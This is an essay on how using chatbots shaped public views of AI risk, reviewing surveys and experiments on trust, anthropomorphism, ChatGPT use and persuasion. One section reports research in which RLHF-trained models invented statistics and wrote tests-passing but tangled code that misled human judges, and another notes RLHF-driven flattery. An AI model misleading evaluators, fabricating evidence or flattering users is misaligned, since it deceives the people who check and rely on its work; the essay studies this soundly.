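If polite chatbots had convinced most people that developers had AI under control, we might expect more trust in those developers than studies often find. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on attitudes to AI, mainly from the United States and the United Kingdom. It found that people generally supported careful management and regulation of AI, but often had only low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves. Trust in governments was often not high either.

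This evidence is indirect, however. Someone who thinks a company can control its AI but is too greedy to bother would report low trust, even though she believes the technical problem is solved. Low trust also doesn't show what trust would have been if chatbots had been rude. And the database of about 1,800 survey questions that Dreksler and colleagues drew on covers studies from 2014 to 2023, mostly before people got used to chatbots.

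General worry about AI is an even poorer measure of perceived control, since a translator may fear for her job because she expects AI to do what her employer tells it. A direct test would need a question such as "How confident are you that developers could stop an AI much more capable than today's from acting against their instructions?" (an invented example). To detect a change, pollsters would have to ask comparable samples the same question over several years. Dreksler and colleagues identified the lack of such high-quality tracking studies and too little use of tested question wordings as two of the main gaps in the field.

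How people think chatbots work also matters, because someone who sees a chatbot as a kind of person may judge its character by its manners, as she would a new colleague's. Dreksler and colleagues reported that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it, though they can also be more concerned about particular risks. It is therefore hard to attribute optimism to ignorance alone.

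Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) asked about this more directly in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They had 1,100 people in ten countries, 200 in the United States and 100 in each of the others, talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes. The participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to pretend to be human. Afterwards, almost 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, 78% as empathetic and 75% as conscious.

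Judging by those numbers, people seem to readily see a character behind the text. But when the researchers asked participants to describe in their own words what, if anything, had made the chatbot seem human or not, participants mostly wrote about the mechanics of conversation. About 32% mentioned how well it flowed, 24% how well the chatbot understood their point of view and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth, and fewer than 0.5% morality. People will agree that a chatbot is conscious or empathetic when a questionnaire includes those words, but the chatbot's moral character does not seem to be what they notice first. The researchers did not ask participants what they concluded about the safety of AI.

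### When a polished answer is wrong

Experiments are better than surveys at isolating the effect of manner. The experiment most relevant to RLHF tested whether the training makes wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks. One was to read a long passage, choose between two answers to a question and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program to solve a problem.

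The researchers then paid people to judge the output, with more money for correct judgments, and didn't tell them whether it came from a model before or after RLHF. The reading task went to 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

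RLHF made the models' output more convincing but hardly any more accurate. The clearest measure is how often people accepted an answer that was wrong, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewarded by a model of human judgments on that task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
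| Reading, rewarded by a model of general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases are 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tested them a little more, so carelessness does not explain the increases.

Wen and colleagues found that before RLHF, a model might begin by defending one answer and end up defending the other, which revealed the mistake. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more believable. One model invented statistics about the economics of academic publishing, and an evaluator agreed with it because of them. The programming model wrote tangled code that was harder to read but passed the few tests the students tried. This polish is different from politeness, but it affects a reader in a similar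 way when she can't check the substance. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, or several thousand words, so few evaluators could have read a whole one in three minutes.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll tried to build on these results and found serious problems in the code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts). During training, the program cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model did not have enough information to find the right answer. The reward model was not given the passage, so its scores could reflect how good an argument sounded but not whether it was true. Under those conditions, a model learns to be persuasive because it can't learn to be right. In the reading task, the models that Chandna and his co-authors trained with this code picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

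They then repeated the training for one of the three settings, the reading task with general user preferences. With full passages, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, though it no longer raised its reward by becoming less accurate. Shortened passages alone therefore don't explain the original result, which may also have depended on the older model. For the programming task, they found that the program had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun the full training. Wen's team told them it had deliberately limited the reward model's information because human judges often lack information too, but the paper did not mention this.

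This criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll still think the danger is plausible, and they agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They did not repeat the part of the experiment with human judges, so that part still shows that people accept more wrong answers from a model that is good at sounding right, however it became so. These experiments don't show how often commercial chatbots become good at sounding right while being wrong.

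### Warmth, human-likeness and flattery

Psychologists often divide people's impressions of others into warmth and competence, and researchers now apply the same division to chatbots. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and finds that sounding competent makes people more willing to accept the technology, while the results for warmth are mixed. In one experiment, people saw less risk in a warmer chatbot but were no more willing to accept it. In another, people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its advice was objectively worse. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites work in which warmth influenced trust more than competence did, and in which warmth made people more inclined to accept an AI's answers when the people were very uncertain.

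Of these cases, the adviser is closest to the reassurance claim, because a pleasant personality made people trust worse advice. But larger and more varied studies suggest that the effect isn't universal. In their second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to versions of a chatbot that differed in how humanlike their design was and how sociable they were. The more humanlike versions had a human name, used emojis and informal language, and varied how fast they replied. The more sociable versions were warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user, while the less sociable ones stuck to facts and the task.

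People rated the version that was humanlike in both respects as more human, by about 0.39 points on a five-point scale, but not as more intelligent or competent. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and a trust game, a standard experiment in which people decide how much real money to risk on a partner's good faith. Trust did not rise consistently, and features that raised trust or engagement in one country could lower them in another.

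A chatbot that acts too friendly can lose people's trust. *CompanionSim* (2026) tested simulated companion-like chatbots on Americans and found that the companion-like behaviour had no statistically significant effect on emotional trust. Older participants liked these chatbots less and thought them less reliable. When a chatbot claimed to have a relationship with the user, every kind of trust the study measured fell. Some honest behaviour also lowered trust. People liked a chatbot less, and thought it less reliable, when it pointed out that it was an AI.

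In the same study, people who used AI more often reported much more trust. The link between frequent use and confidence in a chatbot's reliability was more than twice as strong as the drop in confidence that companion-like behaviour caused among older participants. Frequent use may build trust, or people who already trust AI may use it more, and the study can't show which. In either case, frequent users' trust could be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot's good manners.

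RLHF can directly encourage flattery. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis of Anthropic's RLHF data, in which human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Liking agreement when comparing two answers doesn't show that people trust a chatbot that flatters them, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering. Flattery is probably most effective when users don't recognise it.

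### From trusting an answer to trusting advanced AI

The experiments measure trust in a particular chatbot or a particular answer. Wen's evaluators decided whether one answer was correct. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) used a standard scale with three statements: "I am confident in the chatbot", "The chatbot is reliable" and "I can trust the chatbot". *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants have 18 interactions with a chatbot while the researchers vary either its warmth and competence or two kinds of empathy. Participants then rate the chatbot on qualities that include trust, usefulness and how frustrating it is. In none of these experiments did researchers ask participants whether developers could control a much more powerful system.

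Someone who trusts a chatbot's answer needs several further beliefs to conclude that advanced AI is safe. A man who asks about a rash and trusts the answer would first have to generalise from it to the chatbot's answers on other subjects. He would then have to believe that the chatbot is reliable because it pursues what its developers intend, and that it would go on doing so when nobody could check. Finally, he would have to expect the same methods to work on far more capable systems. He could stop at any of these points, and he may well have drawn no conclusion beyond the answer about his rash.

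People can trust an AI tool with their work without trusting the technology in general, as Leike's own team shows. Leike says Claude writes almost all of the team's research code and does most of the work of reading transcripts. In an informal poll, managers of alignment research were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants. Yet Leike still considers the alignment of superintelligence unsolved.

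Trust in a chatbot and fear of catastrophe can also fall together. Someone who catches a chatbot inventing a legal case may stop trusting its answers but worry less about catastrophe, because a machine that makes such basic mistakes hardly seems capable of taking over the world. A study that measured only trust in the chatbot would count that person as less reassured.

The experiment in *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) comes closer to testing the missing step because it measured trust in automation. Participants reported more of this trust after talking to a chatbot than before the study. The researchers attribute the increase to a good experience with a system that worked and to participants' tendency to treat it as a human partner. Comparing the same people before and after can't separate those two causes, and the second is much closer to what the reassurance claim depends on. To separate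 them, researchers could give some people a courteous chatbot and others an equally capable but rude one, then ask both groups whether developers could keep control of far more powerful AI.

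## The argument that chatbots made AI risk easier to believe

According to the wake-up claim, people who tried ChatGPT found that they had underrated the ability of language models, so they began to expect powerful AI to arrive sooner and took warnings about it more seriously. The reassurance claim is instead about what people conclude from a chatbot's manners.

People can come to see AI as riskier without changing their minds about how hard it is to control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2021 a woman thinks powerful AI has a 10% chance of arriving in her lifetime and a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, so she puts the overall risk at 1%. Using ChatGPT then convinces her that the chance of arrival is 50%. Her estimate of the overall risk rises to 5%, though she thinks AI is as controllable as before. If the chatbot's courtesy also persuades her that powerful AI would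 cause catastrophe only 2% of the time, her estimate returns to 1%. ChatGPT would have made powerful AI seem both more likely and less dangerous to her, but a pollster who asked only about the overall risk would find no change.

### The gap between what people expected and what models could do

Some of the best evidence that people underrated language models comes from forecasts made just before ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part in the tournament between June and October 2022, including experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models later scored significantly higher than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general academic knowledge and reading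 comprehension. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. The forecasts were about future models, so they don't directly show what people thought of the models of 2022. But if practised forecasters expected too little, the general public probably did too.

Paul Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact to this kind of gap. He thought the gap would have closed sooner or later without ChatGPT, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about three and a half months after ChatGPT came out. If he is right, ChatGPT only brought the public's surprise forward by a few months.

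This depends on how people would have first encountered GPT-4. Developers could pay to use InstructGPT for ten months before ChatGPT came out, and the public hardly noticed. If OpenAI had offered GPT-4 only to developers, the gap might have lasted longer. But Microsoft was already building OpenAI's technology into Office and Bing by February 2023, as MIT Technology Review reported in *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). People would probably have come across GPT-4 somewhere, although ChatGPT's success may have made Microsoft move faster.

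Real progress also caused some of the surprise. One commenter under Christiano's post had repeatedly tried to get good dialogue out of an earlier OpenAI model, with unimpressive results. He tried ChatGPT on the day it came out and quickly decided that it was much better. Christiano agreed that OpenAI's models had improved significantly since GPT-3. Learning how fast the models were improving gave the commenter a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. People who had overlooked GPT-3 also had a reason to do so, because they were correcting an old mistake.

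### Why a later surprise might be worse

Christiano developed his warning about a later, more abrupt shock in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He expected governments to respond mainly to what AI can visibly do, unless something dramatic happened first, such as an AI system taking over a data centre. He thought most of the risk over the next few years came from the chance that AI would take humanity by surprise.

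Openness about what AI can do also attracts money to it, so Christiano weighed the harm of speeding up AI against the benefits of informing people. He argued that the people pushing AI forward already knew what it could do and were working about as fast as they could. Outsiders had more to learn, he thought, and governments would respond more to clear information. He made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing this information were five to ten times as large as the harm.

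He was less sure about actually improving AI to avoid a later shock. For language model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, he guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would slow it by half a day later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He also thought a day of preparation would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, so on these guesses the gain and the loss would cancel out.

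Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) had already criticized this kind of reasoning. Conjecture, an AI safety company, argued that nobody can draw a clear line between revealing what existing models can do and discovering new abilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step. According to Conjecture, a small circle of hobbyists knew the trick for a few years before it spread, and its obscurity slowed AI progress considerably. Christiano replied that the trick spread when models became good enough to benefit from it, so its obscurity had caused almost no delay. If he is right, keeping the public unaware of what AI can do adds little safety, but if Conjecture is right, it slows AI progress, and alerting the public early would sacrifice a meaningful delay.

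### Meeting a system in person

The gap can't explain why chatbots also alarmed people who already knew how fast AI was improving. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described this happening to him in a 2023 essay. When he first heard about AI risk in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later found the arguments strong enough to work on the subject, but he still couldn't picture the danger. When he asked someone at the research institute where he worked how to picture an AI killing people, the answer was "whirling knives." He imagined charred cities when he thought of nuclear war, but when he thought of AI he imagined nanobots, which he found hard to picture.

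Carlsmith had expected language models to get much better, but when he first played with one of the new ones, part of him still reacted as though to a "fire alarm". He realised that he had never really imagined being able to just talk to a smart machine, even though he had used Apple's voice assistant, Siri. He compares this to soldiers who would have agreed before leaving home that the trenches would be unpleasant, but did not feel it until they got there.

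A few years earlier, he and a colleague had made a simple model of when advanced AI would arrive. It included a point they called "wake-up", when the world realises what is happening and starts to take it seriously. He thinks they would have recognised 2023 as that point if they could have seen it, though he expected much more waking up to come.

Carlsmith's account is based on his own introspection, and he had thought about AI risk for more than five years. Most people who tried ChatGPT had never accepted the argument, so they had no neglected belief for it to make vivid. His experience is probably a better guide to how specialists reacted. It may also fit some of the scientists who spoke out in 2023, such as the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who changed his mind about how soon the danger might come.

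### How much more worried a person should expect to become

Carlsmith suspected that his growing alarm was a mistake, because if he could predict that a much better model would come out and frighten him, he should have been that worried already.

He explains this with the rule that a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and thinks there is a 60% chance that she will one day put it at 2%. Those cases alone contribute 0.6 × 2% = 1.2% to the average, already more than 1%. The chance of reaching 2% could be as high as 50% only if her estimate fell to zero in every other case. So she should give less than a 50% chance to ever reaching 2% and, by the same reasoning, less than a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%.

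To show how people break the rule, Carlsmith imagined someone who was 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, would be "scary smart".

| | If GPT-6 is scary smart (80%) | If it is not (20%) | Overall risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he would believe on meeting it | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| What he guesses from a distance | 20% | 10% | 18% |

Before GPT-6 comes out, he puts the risk at 18%. When it turns out as he expected, he jumps to 50%, although he was already 80% sure that it would. Carlsmith had done something similar in 2021, when he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%, which implied only about an 8% risk if such AI was built. When he imagined actually facing it, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

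A person can still reasonably expect to become slightly more worried. In an example Carlsmith borrowed from the researcher Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will pass a sign that says so. If the sign doesn't appear, her risk rises to 10%. This rise is likely but small.

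The rule helps to judge whether ChatGPT should have worried people. The woman who went from 1% to 5% reasoned well if an AI this capable surprised her and she had thought such a large change at most 20% likely. If she had expected it, she should have been worried earlier. But most people had never put a number on the risk, and Carlsmith thinks it is better to say "oops" and correct a bad estimate than to stick to it for the sake of consistency.

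The feelings people have when they experience something directly can also mislead them. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who should not trust the fear she will feel on the plane. He generally trusts his future self more about AI, because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement call. A person who became frightened after using ChatGPT may or may not have understood the danger better than before.

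### Excitement and habit

Surprise at what a chatbot can do also excites people. The same events that worried Carlsmith led Google to declare a "Code Red" and Microsoft's chief executive to announce that "the race starts today". A critic of Christiano guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano first thought this unreasonable, but accepted that it was probably right once the critic explained that this was out of a total of $200–500 billion. In the debate over Conjecture's post, one participant said that greater awareness of AI risk had arguably backfired before, because some people responded by trying to build powerful AI faster.

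People who expect powerful AI soon will therefore worry only if they also have some reason to think it dangerous, and a pleasant chat doesn't give them one. The wake-up argument works best for people who had already heard a warning and dismissed it as far-fetched. Others might hear a warning later from a journalist or a scientist, in which case both the chatbot and the warning would have helped persuade them.

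The surprise may also wear off. Before the launch, some OpenAI employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring, because daily exposure to the latest systems had desensitised them, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. Carlsmith noticed the same tendency in himself: "At the least, we get used to stuff fast". When a machine does something he had expected to find frightening, he is still in his usual apartment with his usual back pain, so it is hard to believe that this was what he feared.

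A person can get used to chatbots and still expect powerful AI within ten years. But if her worry depended on the initial shock, it will probably fade as the shock does. Carlsmith adds that people who feel less afraid up close may have learned something, since anyone who would count extra fear as evidence should also count relief.

### Attitudes to chatbots and to more autonomous AI

Seth Herd argued in late 2024 that people's worry or calm about chatbots reveals little about how they will react to more powerful systems. His post, *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with human-like competence that also acts on its own and keeps pursuing goals. Chatbots at the time mostly worked on what a user had asked and then stopped, and it is hard to feel threatened by a system that plans nothing while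 its user is away. Herd noted that people who talked with chatbots at length often became sure they had personalities, but could still be impressed without worrying about a takeover.

Herd thinks this could change suddenly. He compares it to the start of the COVID pandemic, when a few people became very concerned and forcefully told their friends, and average attitudes changed dramatically within weeks. He suggests that widespread job losses could have the same effect, as could AI agents that were visibly human-like but still too incompetent to be dangerous.

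Herd also thinks that people who know current AI well may be harder to alarm. He recalls Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, saying that machine-learning specialists scoff at the idea of AI catastrophe, while ordinary people are shocked that anyone is building machines smarter than humans. Herd thinks this is because specialists picture the systems they work with, while ordinary people picture AI from films, which does have goals of its own. If he is right, using a chatbot could replace a frightening image of AI with a harmless one. That would undercut the wake-up claim, at least for people who had found the films plausible. But Herd was quoting from memory and offered no survey evidence. Films can also make AI risk harder to believe, since Carlsmith laughed at the idea at first because it reminded him of a film.

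Herd's argument weakens both claims as predictions. People whom ChatGPT alarmed may worry about cheating in schools or job losses but not about systems that act on their own. People it reassured may lose their confidence the first time they see such a system. He concedes that attitudes to current AI are some evidence about attitudes to AGI, "but not much", and they should become better evidence as developers build chatbots that act for longer without supervision.

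A sudden shift in public opinion may not include everyone, either. One commenter predicted that between 10% and 50% of the public would end up wanting AI banned at any cost, and that the issue would divide Republicans from Democrats. Herd also worried about polarisation, pointing out that public belief in climate change had fallen while the evidence for it mounted, because the issue had become partisan.

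## What using a chatbot does to a person's view of AI

People who use a chatbot should come away more worried about AI if the wake-up claim is right, and calmer if the reassurance claim is right. Comparing users with non-users is a poor test of this, because people who already like technology are more likely to try ChatGPT. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding at random who uses it.

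### A British experiment in July 2023

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, all of whom had ChatGPT accounts. Participants improved a harsh, badly spelled email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts on universal basic income were, and answered three questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Afterwards, everyone answered the same questions about AI, jobs and government.

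Using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid for their jobs or more negative about AI, contrary to the predictions the researchers had registered in advance.

| Statement | Agreed, without ChatGPT | Agreed, with ChatGPT | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 |
| The government should limit the use of some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 |
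| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 |
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 |
| AI, software or a robot is likely to replace my job within five years | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 |
| I am likely to lose my job within five years for lack of technological skill | 9.2% | 9.4% | +0.2 |

The two differences about jobs are small enough to be due to chance, but the other four are statistically significant. The drop in the share who saw AI as a threat to humanity matters most for the dispute over chatbots. Given the sample size, the true drop could plausibly be from about 4 to 16 points. The measured drop was similar for men and women.

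People who had used ChatGPT were less keen on limiting AI, but they did not want less from government in general. Their support for government-provided training rose by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. Support for guaranteed jobs and for unemployment benefits rose by 0.14 and 0.13 points, though the evidence that these two changes were real was weak. The abstract of the journal version, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), mentions only the stronger support for policies such as training. The researchers think that using ChatGPT made people expect to benefit from AI themselves but worry about others who might not. If so, a pleasant experience with a chatbot can reduce demand for rules on AI while increasing demand for help with its effects.

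### Why the ChatGPT users were less worried

This result is good evidence against a simple version of the wake-up claim, that anyone who sees what a chatbot can do becomes more afraid. It fits the last step of the reassurance claim, that people worry less. But it provides little evidence about the effect of good manners, because no participants used a rude version of ChatGPT or were asked whether developers could control AI.

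ChatGPT's usefulness could explain the result even if participants inferred nothing about control. The vast majority of those who used it rated it useful or very useful, and people may think better of a whole technology just after it has saved them work. Some may also have worried less because ChatGPT seemed weaker than they had imagined. At the end of the survey, participants wrote about what they thought was most important in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market, and the researchers used software to sort the answers into themes. Participants who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly more about the limits of current AI and slightly less about coping with job losses. Using ChatGPT made no difference to how much people wrote about ethics and safety.

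(The researchers had asked for answers in people's own words. They still had to discard 37 from the ChatGPT group that ChatGPT had probably written.)

Part of the gap could also come from the comparison group. These participants knew that a tool could help them but had to do the tasks without it, which may have irritated some of them. In an earlier test of the survey, the researchers included a group they told nothing about AI, but dropped it because many of its members used ChatGPT anyway and their answers were worse. The final results therefore can't show how either group compared with people who had not just been reminded of AI.

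The experiment is a weaker test of whether people are shocked when they first use ChatGPT. YouGov, the polling company that recruited the participants, had asked 34,211 people that spring whether they had used ChatGPT, and the 82% who never had were ineligible because they had no account. Haslberger and his co-authors acknowledged that any "wow" effect would be smaller among account holders than among novices. Yet 23% of the participants said they never used their accounts, and only 30% used them at least once a week. When the researchers left out the frequent users, the results pointed in the same direction, though some were no longer statistically significant. If a first proper try at ChatGPT usually frightened people, the experiment should probably have shown some sign of it.

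The participants also answered straight after the tasks, so the effect may have faded by the following week. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) cautions that the experiment took place when ChatGPT was new and few workplaces depended on it. It predicts that people may fear more for their own jobs as AI improves and it becomes clearer who is losing out.

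### A chat about travel

A later American experiment suggests that a short chat does little to change people's opinions about AI unless AI is the subject. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 people talk to one of six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They tested whether these conversations changed people's views in the same way as a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue in small groups. One such poll, in 2023, covered how chatbots should behave, including how humanlike they should be and what sources they should use.

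Three-quarters of the participants discussed a policy topic with the chatbot, and the rest talked to it about travel. Hewitt and colleagues included the travel group partly because using a chatbot might itself teach people about AI and change their views on chatbot policy. They found no evidence that the travel conversations changed those views in the way deliberation had (p = 0.26, meaning that chance alone would produce a match at least this close about a quarter of the time). They found clear evidence of such a change among people who discussed chatbot policy itself (p = 0.01).

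The travel group's opinions could still have moved in some other direction, since this test only measured changes like those in the deliberative poll. The questions were also about chatbot design, and someone could change her mind about whether AI threatens humanity but not about whether a chatbot should cite its sources. A chat about travel also gives people less reason to be impressed than the British tasks do.

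### Danes before and after ChatGPT

A Danish panel has an advantage over both experiments because it recorded people's opinions before ChatGPT existed. In spring 2022, researchers asked 5,899 people whether the benefits of using AI in healthcare outweighed the risks. Of these, 40% thought so, 18% thought benefits and risks were about equal, 3.3% thought the risks were greater, and 37% were unsure. In 2024 they repeated the question and also asked whether people had used ChatGPT. One in five had, though most of those had only tried it and few used it often.

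People who later tried ChatGPT already differed from those who didn't in 2022, before anyone could use it. 62% of them saw net benefits from AI in healthcare, compared with 35% of the others, and only 19% were unsure, compared with 43%. They were also younger on average (61 versus 66), more often men and better educated. A pollster who first surveyed both groups in 2024 would have found the ChatGPT users much more positive about AI and might have credited ChatGPT, even though there was already a 27-point gap on healthcare in 2022.

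Following the same people over time removes much of this problem. Among those who were unsure in 2022, 29% of the people who went on to use ChatGPT saw net benefits by 2024, compared with 14% of those who did not. The researchers then adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes (the panel came from a health survey that had deliberately recruited many people with diabetes). With these adjustments, users' odds of moving to "benefits" instead of staying unsure were about 3.2 times those of non-users.

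Among people who already had an opinion in 2022, there was no evidence that using ChatGPT made them more positive or more negative, but users were less likely than non-users to become unsure. ChatGPT may therefore have done more to help people form opinions than to change existing ones. When the researchers did not weight the sample to match the wider population, unsure people who tried ChatGPT were also more likely to move towards "risks", though the odds rose more for "benefits".

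The Danish evidence is still weaker than the British experiment because people chose whether to use ChatGPT. If two women of the same age and education were both unsure in 2022, and one then got a job at a software company, she would be more likely both to try ChatGPT and to warm to AI. People can also welcome AI in healthcare while fearing it elsewhere.

The panel as a whole became more sceptical, even though users tended to have a more positive view. The share who saw net benefits fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who saw net risks doubled to 6.7%. Both users and non-users became more sceptical, but users less so. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) found that acceptance of AI also fell in Switzerland after ChatGPT's launch. If ChatGPT made these populations warier, it probably did so mainly through things like the news or changes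 at work, rather than through people's own conversations with it.

### People who use chatbots often

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people, found that by February 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots and 24% used them every day. More people thought chatbots helped their productivity (30%) than thought they hurt it (5%). Yet 40% of all adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one.

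Young adults use AI more than older adults do, but 48% of those under 30 expected it to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. These figures could arise even if using chatbots makes people more optimistic about AI. In the example below, the totals are Pew Research Center's and everything else is invented.

| | Share who use chatbots | Users who expect harm | Non-users who expect harm | Everyone who expects harm |
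|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 70% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| 50 and over | 30% | 30% | 40% | 37% |

Here users are 10 points less worried than non-users of the same age, but the age group with more users is still more worried. Young people might have other reasons for pessimism, such as the job market they are about to enter. Comparing daily users, occasional users and non-users within each age group would avoid this mistake, but it would not account for the difference in outlook that the Danes had before ChatGPT came out.

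*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public about how society should govern AI systems that have experiences of their own, if anyone builds them. Researchers who used generative AI more often were more supportive of developers trying to build such systems, but how often they used it had no significant link to their other views on governance, such as whether governments should regulate now. Researchers' views could also affect their use, since those who are enthusiastic about AI have more reason to use it.

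### Reading or hearing that AI could be catastrophic

Most of these studies asked about everyday AI, such as its effects on jobs or healthcare. The British statement about a "serious threat to humanity" comes closest to catastrophic risk, but it doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. Someone could agree with it while thinking of mass unemployment or fake news. Researchers have measured beliefs about catastrophe more directly in studies of how people respond to arguments about it.

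Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic and other large-scale harms from AI, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The participants answered questions before and after reading, and afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI systems safe.

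The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are with and without a real change in opinion. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not, and the data on safety testing were about 37 times more likely. The result was inconclusive for questions about loss of human control, such as whether people might become unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI.

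Confidence in safety testing is a fairly good measure of perceived control, so this result shows that perceived control can fall within an hour. However, the evidence is weaker than the Bayes factor suggests, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. Some of the apparent change could come from later questions that encouraged more pessimistic answers.

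Another 718 people in the same study read neutral explanations of AI. Some versions described AI in human terms, such as thinking and making decisions, and others did not. The wording made little or no difference to what people believed. A text's content seems to matter more than whether it makes AI sound like a person, at least over a single sitting.

Hearing an argument in person can also raise people's estimates of AI risk. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. They were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming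 that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and the rest did not change theirs.

People who had heard least about the subject raised their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little, the average rose by 12 points and nobody's estimate fell. It rose by 10 points among those with moderate knowledge and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

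This audience was far from typical, since 93% agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the poll was anonymous. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own event, and the study had no comparison group.

### How easily an argument moves people

Reading a single argument on a screen barely changed how dangerous ordinary Americans thought AI was. In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young polled about 500 of them for AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or take away much of humanity's power, then read one argument for the danger and estimated again. Afterward, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same, and the average rose by only about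 1.3%.

An earlier, smaller round had produced the opposite result. Each argument in that round came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling. Seeing that an objection existed may have been enough to reassure them.

Grace and Young also included a dummy argument that AI might threaten humanity, which consisted only of the claim that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of eleven arguments. It did poorly at raising their estimates, but two of the real arguments did worse, and the worst was an appeal to expert opinion. A commenter suggested that participants, who had started at 24% on average, might have adjusted towards the 5% that this appeal gave as an example of an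 expert's estimate.

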